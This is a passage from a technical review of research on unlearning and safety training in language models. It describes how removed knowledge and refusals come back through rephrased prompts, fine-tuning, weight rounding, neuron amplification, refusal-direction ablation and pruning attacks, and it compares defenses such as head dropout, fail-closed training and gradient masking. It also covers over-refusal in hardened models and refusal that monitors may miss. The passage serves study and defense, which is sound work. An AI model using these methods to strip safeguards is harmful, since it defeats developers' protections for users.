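Removed knowledge or behavior may return without any change to the weights if a rephrased prompt avoids the suppression. Fine-tuning on related data may also undo the suppression. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models resumed harmful answers after fine-tuning on 30 examples, and unlearned models in *LACUNA* leaked email addresses after training on other people's data. Sometimes fine-tuning on harmless data is enough. Rounding the weights to save memory can also bring some knowledge back.

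### Preference training and toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a diffuse edit can be reversed by changes in a few places. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But training barely changed the weights, and the neurons that promote toxic words remained. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that those neurons fired less.

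The researchers then strengthened the input weights of seven of the model's roughly 98,000 neurons. This raised the toxicity score to 0.458 without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which shows that training had bypassed the toxic behavior without removing it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) revised the earlier explanation of how the training works. It tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, setting only the activations of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their levels after training. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward toxicity.

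When they changed only the neurons that moved the model away from toxicity, toxicity fell about as much as it did with DPO in two models and more in the other two. The larger effect is unsurprising, since this change leaves out the neurons that push toward toxicity. So the edit is even more diffuse than Lee, Bai and colleagues had thought. Their reversal still holds, because amplifying a few toxic neurons can override the training even if the training reduced toxicity mostly through other neurons.

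### Prompts that revive an edited fact

Knowledge editing has a similar weakness. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edit worked on a plain prompt, but the model went back to its old answer when the prompt first asked whether Joe Biden was the president. They call this superficial editing.

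Researchers tested several editing methods with three kinds of opening text. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first, models edited with AlphaEdit reverted to that answer in 72.5 percent of test cases. The researchers had built the test set from cases in which reversion occurred, so this figure is not a general failure rate.

Comparing activations with and without the opening text showed that the opening weakened the new answer in the early layers at the subject's last token, but the old answer still ranked below it. Certain attention heads later wrote the old answer to the end of the prompt. In models edited with ROME, zeroing those heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent, so the heads explain part of the reversion. The same kind of analysis found active heads of this sort in a Llama 3.2 3B model that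 had undergone unlearning.

This fits the evidence that a model can retrieve a fact by more than one route. ROME changes the lookup in an MLP layer and leaves later attention heads untouched. But all three openings mention the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Openings that hint at the old answer without naming it would help distinguish between these explanations.

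### Neurons that learn to suppress

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression directly. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation h by the gradient of the correct answer's probability P:

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against the answer. Here, each number inside an attention module also counts as a neuron. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences, while hiding it should create new negative ones.

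Most of the unlearning methods tested increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The new suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a head attends to, so they may cut the link between the question and the stored answer.

Another sign that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed was that the model did worse than chance. After unlearning with gradient difference, the researchers converted the activations in layers 18 to 27 of Llama 3.2 3B into token scores. The right answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about 20 percent of the time. A model that had lost the fact should be at 50 percent, because ranking the right answer lower so reliably requires information about what it is.

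The researchers then tried to bring the facts back by retraining each unlearned model on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. The table shows the highest accuracy they observed, in percent. The last method is gradient difference with an added penalty for new negative influence.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, some facts | Llama 3.2 3B, harmless data | Qwen2.5 3B, some facts | Qwen2.5 3B, harmless data |
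|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| Pushing activations in a random direction | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| With penalty on suppression | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

Every model started at zero percent accuracy because the researchers kept only questions that it had answered wrongly after unlearning. The questions have three options, so a model that began guessing at random would rise to 33 percent without recovering any knowledge. The scores of 50 percent or more are good evidence that knowledge had remained. Most of the results for harmless data are not good evidence, because ten of the twelve results across the six existing methods and two models were no better than guessing.

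The low scores in the last row show that the penalized models still gave mostly wrong answers after retraining, but this alone does not prove that the facts were gone. The penalized Llama model's activations are better evidence, because in them the right answer ranked above a random wrong one about half the time, as expected if the facts had been erased.

### Harmless data with the same sentence structure

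Training on some harmless data revives forgotten facts, but data on a related subject have less of an advantage than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that BLUR's comparison was unfair because its datasets differed in size, and larger ones gave the model more updates. Once they gave every dataset the same number of updates and reported the best result during training, most of the advantage of related subjects disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler revived about as much as text about the books.

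They then separated subject from sentence structure, using the dataset of invented authors. They made Llama 2 7B forget ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names in response to questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions with the same wording as the test, but about different authors. To measure similarity of wording, they used

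similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

By this measure, "cat" and "cart" score 0.75, since they differ by one letter out of four. The set with matching wording scored 0.45 against the test questions, while the set about the same authors scored 0.23.

Questions with matching wording revived the names much more effectively than questions about the same authors under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, questions with matching wording brought names back within a few updates, while those about the same authors revived none. The set about the same authors should have had an advantage, because it contained their names. The revived names are strong evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess an invented full name exactly.

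Nearly all answers to these questions begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured how much less likely unlearning had made each part and found that it suppressed the phrase more than the name. The name seems to return because retraining on similar sentences restores the phrase that leads into it.

When the forget set was paraphrased in many different ways beforehand, unlearning suppressed phrases and names about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget the names.

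### How large a gap between tests should be

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 19 variants of unlearning methods with a weak test and a strong one. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried to make it forget personal details such as email addresses. For the weak test they asked the model for a detail directly, and for the strong test they first fine-tuned it on 50 examples. For 15 of the 19 variants, the share of details the model produced was more than 50 percentage points higher on the strong test.

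That gap exaggerates how much the methods had hidden. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, produced 14.5 percent of the details when asked directly and 60.6 percent after fine-tuning, a gap of 46 points. Much of the difference therefore arises because direct questions fail to draw out details the model knows. Fine-tuning also taught a model that had never seen the emails to produce 13.1 percent of the details, up from almost zero, perhaps because many addresses follow a pattern.

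These two models make it possible to calculate how much of the knowledge specific to the emails came back:

share regained = (score − 13.1) / (60.6 − 13.1)

The table applies this to four methods. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the model's answers about news match the correct ones.

| Model | Direct question | After fine-tuning | Share regained | News questions |
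|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the emails | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Original | 14.5 | 60.6 | 100 | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 | 87 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 | 92 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 66.0 | 111 | 10.0 |
| Pushing activations in a random direction | 0.0 | 18.3 | 11 | 8.4 |

By this measure, NPO removed less than a tenth of the knowledge. The comparison is exact only for NPO, which received the same three passes through the examples as the two comparison models. The other three methods received ten, which may explain why DPO exceeded 100 percent. The extra passes also make the last method's resistance more impressive, although that method badly damaged the model's other answers.

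Much of the forgetting appears to have been shallow. After NPO, the model's activations stayed more than 98 percent similar to the original model's until layer 24 of 28, then diverged sharply. This overall score could miss a small but important change, but it is consistent with the fine-tuning results. Chen and colleagues then trained the model so that its activations from layer 20 onward matched those of the model before it had seen the emails. Fine-tuning recovered 34 percent of the details, or 44 percent by the measure in the table, and the news answers did not suffer. Developers can use this method only if they have an earlier version of the model without the knowledge.

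Gradient ascent on a fifth of the personal details (the forget set) also suppressed details about other people. Fine-tuning then restored 54.3 percent of the forget set and 54.7 percent of the rest. Details whose gradients resembled those of the forget set were suppressed most, while connections between people in the email network made no difference. All the questions followed one template, so unlearning may have suppressed the response to the template instead of the individual details. That would match what Yoon and colleagues found with authors' names.

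### Rounding the weights

Developers usually compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight with less precision, which is called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a simple rounding rule:

Q(w) = Δ × round((w − w_min) / Δ) + w_min

where Δ is the step between allowed values. If w_min is 0 and Δ is 0.1, then 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5. A change from 0.52 to 0.54 during unlearning would therefore vanish. Steps are about 16 times larger with 4 bits than with 8, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that protecting a model's other abilities tends to produce just the sort of small, diffuse changes that rounding hides.

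Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how small these changes are. If unlearning may raise the loss on retained data by at most ε, the change to each weight is limited to about

√(2ε / (nF))

where n is the number of weights changed and F is the average sensitivity of the loss to them. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take ε = 0.02, F = 1 and n = 8.03 billion. The limit is then √(0.04 / 8,030,000,000), or about 0.0000022. The rounding step is about 0.00084, which is 380 times larger. Setting the limit equal to the step and solving for n gives about 57,000 weights, or 0.0007 percent of the model. The value of F is only a rough guess, but the changes that Sadhu and colleagues measured were also 47 to 828 times smaller than the step.

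By this arithmetic, most individual changes vanish, but their combined effect may not. Suppose the original weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries. A change 380 times smaller than the rounding step would push about one weight in 380 over a boundary, and that weight would move by a full step. In a model with 8 billion weights, about 21 million would move, all in the same direction as the unlearning change. On average, the total change would be the same as before rounding.

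The measured effects of rounding are modest. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 76.3 percent of four-option questions about hazardous biology correctly. Gradient ascent lowered this to 26.0 percent, about the level of guessing, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 31.0 percent, recovering a tenth of the loss. After NPO, rounding lowered accuracy from 44.3 to 42.3 percent. Across two models and three hazardous subjects, rounding after existing methods changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +13.3 points. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2025 that rounding could restore up to 83 percent of forgotten knowledge, so the effect evidently depends heavily on the method and the setting.

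*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers another explanation. Unlearning often finds weights that make the model forget, but slightly different weights would not. Rounding the weights then moves the model out of this narrow region. If that is the main cause, adding random noise as large as the rounding error should also bring the knowledge back.

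Concentrating the edit may help in either case. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes larger changes in selected layers and finds that more of them cross a 4-bit rounding boundary than when the edit covers the whole model. Sadhu and colleagues change about 3.2 percent of the weights, in ten MLP layers that strongly affect the forgotten answers. They estimate that this is still thousands of times too many, so they enlarge every change that is smaller than the rounding step. Accuracy on the biology questions was 43.0 percent before rounding and 39.0 percent after, with a loss of 3 points in general knowledge.

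The choice of layers seems to affect how much the model forgets more than it affects whether the forgetting survives rounding. With randomly chosen layers, accuracy was 50.0 percent before rounding and 47.6 percent after. When the researchers kept their chosen layers but did not enlarge the changes, accuracy was 51.3 percent before and 50.5 percent after, so the knowledge did not return then either. Surviving rounding is a much weaker requirement than surviving fine-tuning, which can change weights in whatever way best restores an answer.

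### Designing a fair test of permanence

The training data in a relearning test must not contain the facts being tested, or the model may learn them again. The tested facts should also be hard to infer from those in the training data. A few company email addresses, for example, may reveal the format of all the rest.

Researchers should train every model for the same number of updates, rather than the same number of passes through the data, because datasets differ in size. Recovery can peak partway through training, so Yoon and colleagues check every step and report the highest score. A model that shows little recovery after a few updates may still recover after more, so researchers should always report how much training they tried.

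The test also needs a model that never had the knowledge, fine-tuned in the same way. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, similarly argue that researchers should judge forgetting by how easily a model relearns the data, compared with a model retrained without it. In their image-classification example, several methods seemed to remove a category, but the resulting models relearned it quite differently from the retrained model. Fine-tuning the original model in the same way shows how much there was to recover. Without both comparisons, a score of 54 percent in *PrivUn* is hard to interpret.

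Retraining a large model from scratch without some of its data is usually too expensive, so a complete test is practical mainly for facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. For knowledge from the original training, researchers could run a rough test by training the unlearned model on both the removed facts and comparable facts it never learned. If it relearns the removed facts with much less training than it needs for the new ones, some of the old knowledge is probably still in the model.

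## Training a model to spread safety or confine knowledge

A developer who releases a model's weights wants refusal to survive tampering and dangerous knowledge to be easy to delete. Ordinary training tends to produce the reverse. Removing one direction stops most refusals, while a fact is spread over many neurons and often has backup routes. Training produces both arrangements, and several groups have changed it to get different ones. Some try to make refusal redundant, so that it continues when parts of the model fail. Others confine knowledge of a subject to weights chosen in advance, so that deleting those weights removes it.

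### Switching off heads at random

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked attention heads by how far their outputs extend along the refusal direction. In four Llama and Qwen chat models, zeroing the highest-ranked heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, zeroing 50 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads led it to answer a request about poisoning someone's food.

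The researchers then fine-tuned the models with attention-head dropout. When a model trains on refusals to harmful requests, the method switches off each head with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the remaining heads. It leaves every head on when the model trains on ordinary instructions.

The toy model of refusal shows why dropout should spread refusal across heads. Suppose a single head writes the full 4 along r. The model fails to refuse whenever dropout removes that head, which is half the time. If ten heads write 0.4 each, dropout doubles the output of each surviving head to 0.8, so any three are enough to pass the threshold of 2. At least three survive about 95 percent of the time, so training favors the second arrangement.

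After this training, harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. Four jailbreak methods that had worked on 38 to 100 percent of requests now worked on at most 4 percent, except in Qwen2 7B, where two of them still worked on 8 and 21 percent. Most scores on tests of general ability changed by less than two points. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 2.5 points, although the benchmark for these was deliberately hard and three of the models refused more than half of its requests even before the training.

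Huang and colleagues mainly compare the trained models with the originals, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dropout and how much from extra training on refusals. Refusal that is spread over heads may still be concentrated in direction, as in the original toy model.

### Learning to refuse without the known directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, work on directions instead. Engineers call a lock "fail-closed" if it stays shut when part of it breaks, and the researchers want refusal to behave the same way. Their training repeats a loop:

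1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing, using a gradient search like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used.
2. Ablate this direction and all those found earlier, at every layer and position, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, using 5,000 harmful requests. With the ablation off, also train it to keep its original answers to 4,700 harmless prompts.
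4. Search the retrained model for the next direction, up to a total of ten.

Step 2 extends the earlier formula for ablating one direction to a whole set:

h' = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the activation, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. If h is (3, 4, 5) and those directions are the first two axes, h' is (0, 0, 5). The model can then learn to refuse only by using the remaining directions.

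Ablating the whole list is essential. In Llama 3 8B, researchers compared the full method with a version that ablated only the newest direction in each round. Both versions produced several directions that could each cause refusals when added to harmless prompts. But removing all ten directions raised harmful answers to 97 percent with the simpler version and to only 1 percent with the full one. A model can therefore have several directions that are each enough to cause refusal and still have no working backup once all of them are removed.

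The 1 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the training had already disabled those same ten directions. Searching the finished model for an eleventh direction would be a harder test.

The jailbreak results don't have this problem. The researchers tried six attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and three searched for prompts that worked against the defended model itself. The defense cut the average success rate from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. The worst remaining case was Gemma 2 9B, where an attack that reverses the order of words still succeeded 21.5 percent of the time. Different attacks also weakened different directions. In Llama 3 8B, two attacks cut activity by more than half along the first two directions, but by only 25 to 45 percent along the next three.

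The method made the models more cautious than its headline figure suggests. Coalson and Hong report that the defended models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests, more than any rival defense. That figure averages ordinary instructions, which models almost never refuse, with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the latter alone, average compliance fell from 92.4 to 79.6 percent. Llama 2 7B fell from 72 to 46 percent, while Qwen2.5 14B improved slightly. (Each model saw only 50 of these prompts, so the individual figures are rough.)

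### Learning to refuse without the known neurons

An attacker who has the weights can also prune neurons. *NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), applies a similar loop to neurons while a developer fine-tunes a model for a task. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless requests. The method trains the model to refuse harmful requests with and without zeroing the 5 percent of neurons that have the largest classifier weights. It refits the classifiers every 200 steps because refusal can move to other neurons as the model's weights change.

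NeuroStrike, a pruning attack, got harmful answers from an undefended Llama 3.1 8B on 89 percent of requests. With the full defense, the rate was 4 percent. It was 29 percent when the researchers chose the neurons once and never updated the list, so updating the list made the defense much stronger. The defended models kept most of their accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. On school mathematics, Llama fell from 65 to 62 percent and Qwen2.5 7B from 65 to 58 percent.

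The training could also have increased over-refusal, which the main experiments do not measure. A model that refused nearly everything outside its task would score very well against these attacks. The safety data contain only harmful requests, each paired with a stock refusal. The task data discourage refusals within the task, such as classifying film reviews, but no examples teach the model to keep answering harmless questions outside it, such as how to kill a computer process.

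Gao and colleagues also prove that the defense lowers an upper bound on the attacker's success. In the proof, each of s safety neurons gives the attacker an independent chance α of success, and the defense protects a share ρ of them:

P(undefended) = 1 − (1 − α)^s

P(defended) = 1 − (1 − α)^((1−ρ)s)

With 20 neurons, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the chance falls from 88 to 34 percent. But the proof assumes that the neurons disabled during training are no longer useful to an attacker, and that the attacker ignores any new neurons that now serve the same function. These assumptions are the main things that need to be established, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

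Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, disable safety-relevant neurons more gradually. They identify these neurons by comparing activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They freeze the neurons and prune the most important ones first, then prune more at regular intervals while training the model to favor safe answers with direct preference optimization (DPO). By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the original neurons. The researchers then restore them all, so the finished model has both the old mechanism and whatever replaced it.

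The table shows how harmful the models' answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, under three attacks before and after this training. TwinBreak is the pruning attack whose search method the defense uses.

| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction ablated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
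| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The fourth column is the most interesting because the training never ablated a direction. Forcing refusal onto other neurons evidently also made refusal depend less on any single direction in the residual stream. Tripling the number of TwinBreak's pruning rounds raised Llama 3 8B's score only from 0.11 to 0.25, still far below the original 0.81.

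In Gemma 2 2B, preference training with gradual pruning of the chosen neurons lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.23. In a control without pruning, preference training lowered it to 0.52, so about two-fifths of the improvement came from the further safety training. Pruning all the chosen neurons at the start gave 0.38, while pruning random neurons gave 0.50, hardly better than no pruning. By contrast, random dropout works with attention heads, perhaps because it disables half of them, in a new combination each time, and so often hits the important ones.

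General abilities changed little, with losses of at most 3.7 points on five benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points.

Resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of resistance to pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breaker, an earlier defense that disrupts a model's activations when the model begins to produce harmful text. In Llama 3 8B, it stopped jailbreak prompts slightly better than their own method. Yet under NeuroStrike, the defended model's harmfulness score was 0.79, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.84.

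### Whether spread-out refusal survives fine-tuning

All four methods make refusal harder to remove by ablation, pruning or clever prompts. None of their main experiments fine-tunes the hardened model on harmful answers, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude such attacks. NeuronGuard fine-tunes its models, but with the defense running throughout, so its results don't show what happens when someone else trains the released model without the defense.

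The protection against ablation may not carry over to fine-tuning. Ablation has to find and disable every mechanism that can produce a refusal, so extra mechanisms make it harder. Fine-tuning only has to make the final answer compliant. Suppose that in the toy model, a later layer produces a refusal when it receives a signal from either of two independent directions. Fine-tuning could change that layer and leave both directions intact, much as it bypassed the frozen weights in earlier experiments.

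Spreading refusal could still make fine-tuning attacks slower or more damaging to the model. A simple test would be to fine-tune hardened and ordinary models on the same harmful examples and count how many examples it takes to make each comply with harmful requests.

### Giving a subject its own weights

Even a perfectly robust refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it after training, but nobody knows which weights hold it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the developer choose where the knowledge will be stored before training begins. The developer reserves a small part of the network for one subject, lets text on that subject update mainly that part, and deletes that part after training. *LACUNA* similarly planted invented personal data in known weights, but its purpose was to test unlearning methods.

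Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their largest experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. A classifier sorted the training text into three groups, which the method treats differently:

- Text on the subject to remove passes through the whole network, but updates only the reserved weights.
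- A sample of text on other subjects passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text, including anything the classifier missed, trains the model normally.

The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal at the activations in some layers. This disturbed learning in earlier parts of the network and still let the unwanted text change some shared weights. Selective gradient masking first computes the updates for every weight and then discards the unwanted ones.

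### Mislabeled text

The main advantage of selective gradient masking over removing documents (data filtering) is that it better tolerates classifier errors. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. With selective gradient masking, much of what the model learns from a missed document still ends up in the reserved weights. Once those weights are good at predicting text about the subject, the model relies mostly on them for such text, so the other weights have less error to correct and learn less about the subject.

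Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting its Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of these numbers:

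leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1 by definition. Spanish text also changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, even with the masking turned off, which supports the explanation.

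However, two languages are easy to tell apart. Biology is a more realistic target because articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also contain some biology.

### The price of removing biology

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, in which about 3.7 percent of the text was labeled as biology. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on related subjects.

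To make the losses comparable, they converted each into computing power. A penalty of 5 percent means an ordinary model could have done equally well with 5 percent less training. The penalty should be high for biology and low elsewhere. The last column shows how much biology text the model had to train on before it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | General subjects | Related subjects | Biology | Biology tokens to relearn |
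|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| Later unlearning (RMU) | – | – | – | 13 million |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the training time they saved was used for more general text. Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but its 38 percent penalty on those subjects is still a substantial loss. Masking would therefore not give a developer a model that is good at medicine but lacks knowledge of biology.

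Relearning biology took only a seventh as long after RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations in a random direction, as it did after masking. The original training corpus, Wikipedia, contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning after masking took about two-thirds as much biology text. This looks much more like learning the subject again than like uncovering hidden knowledge.

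Masking still resisted relearning no better than strict filtering did. Some of its resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse. When Shilov and colleagues started fine-tuning from less-trained filtered models that matched the masked model's general ability, masking's advantage over the weak filter disappeared in the later stages.

One training run can also produce two models, a complete one for trusted biologists and one without the reserved weights for everyone else. But strict masking makes the complete model learn biology inefficiently, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights improved the complete model considerably, and deleting the reserved weights still removed much of its biology knowledge.

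### Separate neurons for six million articles

Reserving weights for each subject becomes impractical when a developer may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright claim. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead assigns each document a combination of shared neurons. In each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always active and another 8,000 form a pool. The title of a Wikipedia article determines a random set of 100 neurons from the pool, called its sinks. When the model reads that article, its sinks are the only neurons in the pool that are active.

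Each sink neuron is used for about one in 80 articles, or 75,000 of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million. But two articles share only 1.25 sink neurons per layer on average, and almost no two use the same combination.

The training never labels a fact as specific to one article. The always-active neurons are updated on every article, and these updates interfere with anything they learn from just one. An article's sinks receive far less interference, so they learn its unique facts first, leaving the other neurons little to learn from those facts. Facts that recur across many articles accumulate in the always-active neurons.

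To unlearn an article, the researchers replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article, then compared the result with a model that had never seen the article. Facts found only in the unlearned article largely disappeared, while facts shared with other articles survived, much as in the comparison model. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On four general benchmarks, the model with sinks averaged 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

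In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues assigned the Harry Potter books their own sinks. With those sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them learned them. By contrast, NPO's effect on an ordinary model disappeared within ten steps of fine-tuning.

These tests switch the sinks off but leave their weights in the model. This protects a model on a developer's own servers, but someone who downloaded the weights could switch the sinks back on. A developer could zero those weights permanently, but each sink also serves other articles. Deleting one article this way would remove about 1 percent of every other article's sinks, and deleting 80 would remove more than 60 percent of the pool of sinks. Permanent deletion therefore seems practical for a few articles at this size, but not for thousands.

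Before training, the developer also has to decide what counts as a source, and requests that involve several sources remain an unsolved problem. When testing what the model knew, the researchers supplied the sinks for the right article, but a deployed model would have to choose them for each question. They have not yet tested whether the arrangement survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

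### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make a subject hard to relearn without confining it to a particular part of the model. They first remove the most strongly medical documents, which amount to 20 percent of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

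The table shows how many tokens of PubMed text (biomedical research papers) each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Each figure is a multiple of the number needed after filtering alone. Token filtering removes individual medical words instead of whole documents.

| Parameters | Token filtering | Later unlearning (RMU) | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
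| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The growth with model size is striking, but the last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the researchers used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering in the largest models. Performance on biology fell only slightly more than it did with filtering alone, and general prediction hardly changed.

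The absolute numbers are small. In the largest model, 20.4 times as many tokens means 2.09 million instead of 0.10 million. The 2.09 million tokens are about 1.5 million words, or 0.01 percent of the original training text, and would not delay a determined attacker for long. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a little PubMed text probably helps any model quickly by teaching it the style of research papers. On medical exam questions, suppression stayed ahead of document filtering throughout the attack, but token filtering had caught up with suppression by the end.

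Gradient ascent's success here is surprising, since its effects often fade quickly when developers apply it to a finished model. It plausibly works here because a filtered model has much less hidden knowledge for further training to uncover. Consistent with this, suppression at 113 million parameters gave a much better trade-off with general ability when the researchers also filtered the data.

Training details can also make suppression look more successful than it is. Optimizers keep a running record of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally use separate records for learning and suppression. When learning and suppression shared a record, medical loss was far higher at the end of training than with separate records, but nearly all of the difference vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing a record also badly damaged the model's performance on biology.

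Nobody has yet compared DETER directly with selective gradient masking. The two methods could be combined, since suppression adds resistance beyond filtering and masking catches text that a filter misses.

### Small models and overlapping subjects

The experiments on confining and suppressing knowledge use models with at most about 1 billion parameters, because each experiment requires training a model from scratch. Models this small can't do well on tests of dangerous knowledge, so researchers mostly measure how well the models predict text about a harmless substitute topic, such as biology or medicine. In these studies, leakage falls and resistance to relearning rises as models get larger, but these trends would have to hold over at least a thousandfold increase in size to apply to the largest current models.

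Larger models may also be better at working out what their training data omit. A model trained on chemistry, cell biology and laboratory methods could infer some of what a developer removed. It can also use information in a user's prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect masking, like filtering, to have this weakness, and recommend masking as one of several layers of protection.

### Correcting a hardened model

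Training that protects a behavior from attackers also makes it harder for the developer to change. After training, a developer may discover that the model refuses harmless questions about medicine or personal finance. A small adjustment along the refusal direction might help in an ordinary model, but it should do little in a model trained to refuse through many independent mechanisms, because that training was meant to make refusal resist such adjustments.

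Spreading refusal could also make it harder to monitor. In Coalson and Hong's Llama 3 model, the last five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, yet the model still refused when all ten were ablated. They suspect that the model had come to represent refusal nonlinearly, in a form their search could not detect. A monitor that measures activity along known directions might also miss it.

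The experiments don't measure how much harder correction becomes. If ordinary fine-tuning still changes a hardened model easily, developers can correct it, but attackers can remove its refusals the same way. If fine-tuning fails, neither can change it this way. It would therefore make sense to fix over-refusal before hardening a model, and to keep an unhardened copy.

Mistakes in confining knowledge are easier to reverse, provided the developer keeps the deleted weights. The developer could give a hospital the complete model and release the public version without those weights. Suppressing knowledge during pretraining doesn't allow this, because the developer never has a complete model.
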